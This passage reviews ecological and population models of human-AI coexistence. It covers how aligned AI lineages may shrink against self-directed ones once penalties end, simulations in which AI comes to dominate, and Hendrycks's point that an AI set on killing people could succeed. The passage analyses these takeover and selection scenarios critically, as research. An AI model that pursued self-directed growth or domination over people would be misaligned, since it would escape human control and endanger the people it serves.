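Once penalties end, the gains can disappear. Suppose people then help all systems alike, aligned systems use 5% of their resources to help people, and failures are rare. Within 50 AI generations, a fully aligned lineage shrinks to about 8% of its former size relative to a self-directed one. The decline can also be slow enough to mislead. In other simulations, where people kept directing repairs to helpful systems, the average aligned share stayed at 87% or more during the first human generation after controls ended. Its long-run level was between 20% and 48%, and it typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to that level.

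These results all depend on members of a lineage acting independently, so that some can help people while others make copies. If every copy does the same thing in a given generation, selection favours either full alignment or none. The model also leaves out the companies that decide which systems to build, and its equation for human growth is not based on any account of how people earn a living.

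### A model that starts from mutual benefit

In Chakraborty's model, AI supplies people with prediction, automation and physical help, and people supply AI with data, energy and maintenance, so each side's success raises the other's. Chakraborty proved that the system settles into a single stable state from any starting point if governance, penalties for conflict and limits on growth together outweigh this mutual reinforcement.

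The proof guarantees less than it seems to, because the model assumes that the system always moves towards a higher score on a scale that rewards safety, mutual benefit and reversible decisions and penalizes conflict. Chakraborty also defines a "coexistence equilibrium" as any state in which all change stops, so people may not be thriving in it unless further conditions hold.

Chakraborty's simulations use a simpler version with four quantities: human wellbeing, AI development, the strength of governance and the level of conflict. Of 1,225 starting points, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI and 7% to a state in which neither side gained much. The initial level of AI development mattered most, and AI that started out highly developed usually ended up dominating. On an index of coexistence, moderate governance scored 0.99, no governance 0.32 and excessive governance 0.35. Chakraborty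 chose the grid of starting points and does not present the percentages as forecasts.

Lo and Zhao's model is a harder test of mutual benefit than Chakraborty's, because lineages that help people must outgrow lineages that don't. Chakraborty's model cannot show whether helpful systems would survive such competition. In both models, the outcome can depend on how far AI has developed before people are protected.

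### Deliberate action, law, ownership and trade

The ecological models cover populations that affect each other by using up resources, supporting shared enemies or changing their surroundings. They leave out deliberate attack and deliberate protection. An AI system that set out to kill people could succeed with no niche overlap, and any advantage people gained from being rare would not help if the system searched for the last survivors. Hendrycks points out that the survival of tigers and gorillas now depends entirely on people. These species can persist even if no mechanism is strong enough to offset human advantages, but only while people choose to protect them.

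Law can change a competition coefficient directly. If AI systems and their operators could not acquire farmland, and courts enforced the rule, AI would take none of it, however capable it became. The rule would act as a refuge, but only for as long as people could enforce it. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between countries to weaken such restraints over time, though he allows that unprecedented global coordination could prevent this.

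For now, people own the machines and decide how many to run, so what looks like competition between people and AI may be competition between the owners of AI and everyone else. A two-species model cannot represent this because it gives all people the same growth rate.

Trade can reverse the sign of the interaction. If AI made food cheaper, each additional system might raise human population growth, and α12 would be negative. Chesson's formulas for ρ and κ do not work in this case, because they take square roots of products and ratios of the α's, which can now be negative. But people need something to sell to be able to trade. If machines did every job for less than the price of a worker's food, people with land or shares could prosper while people who had only their labour went hungry, even with more food available than before.
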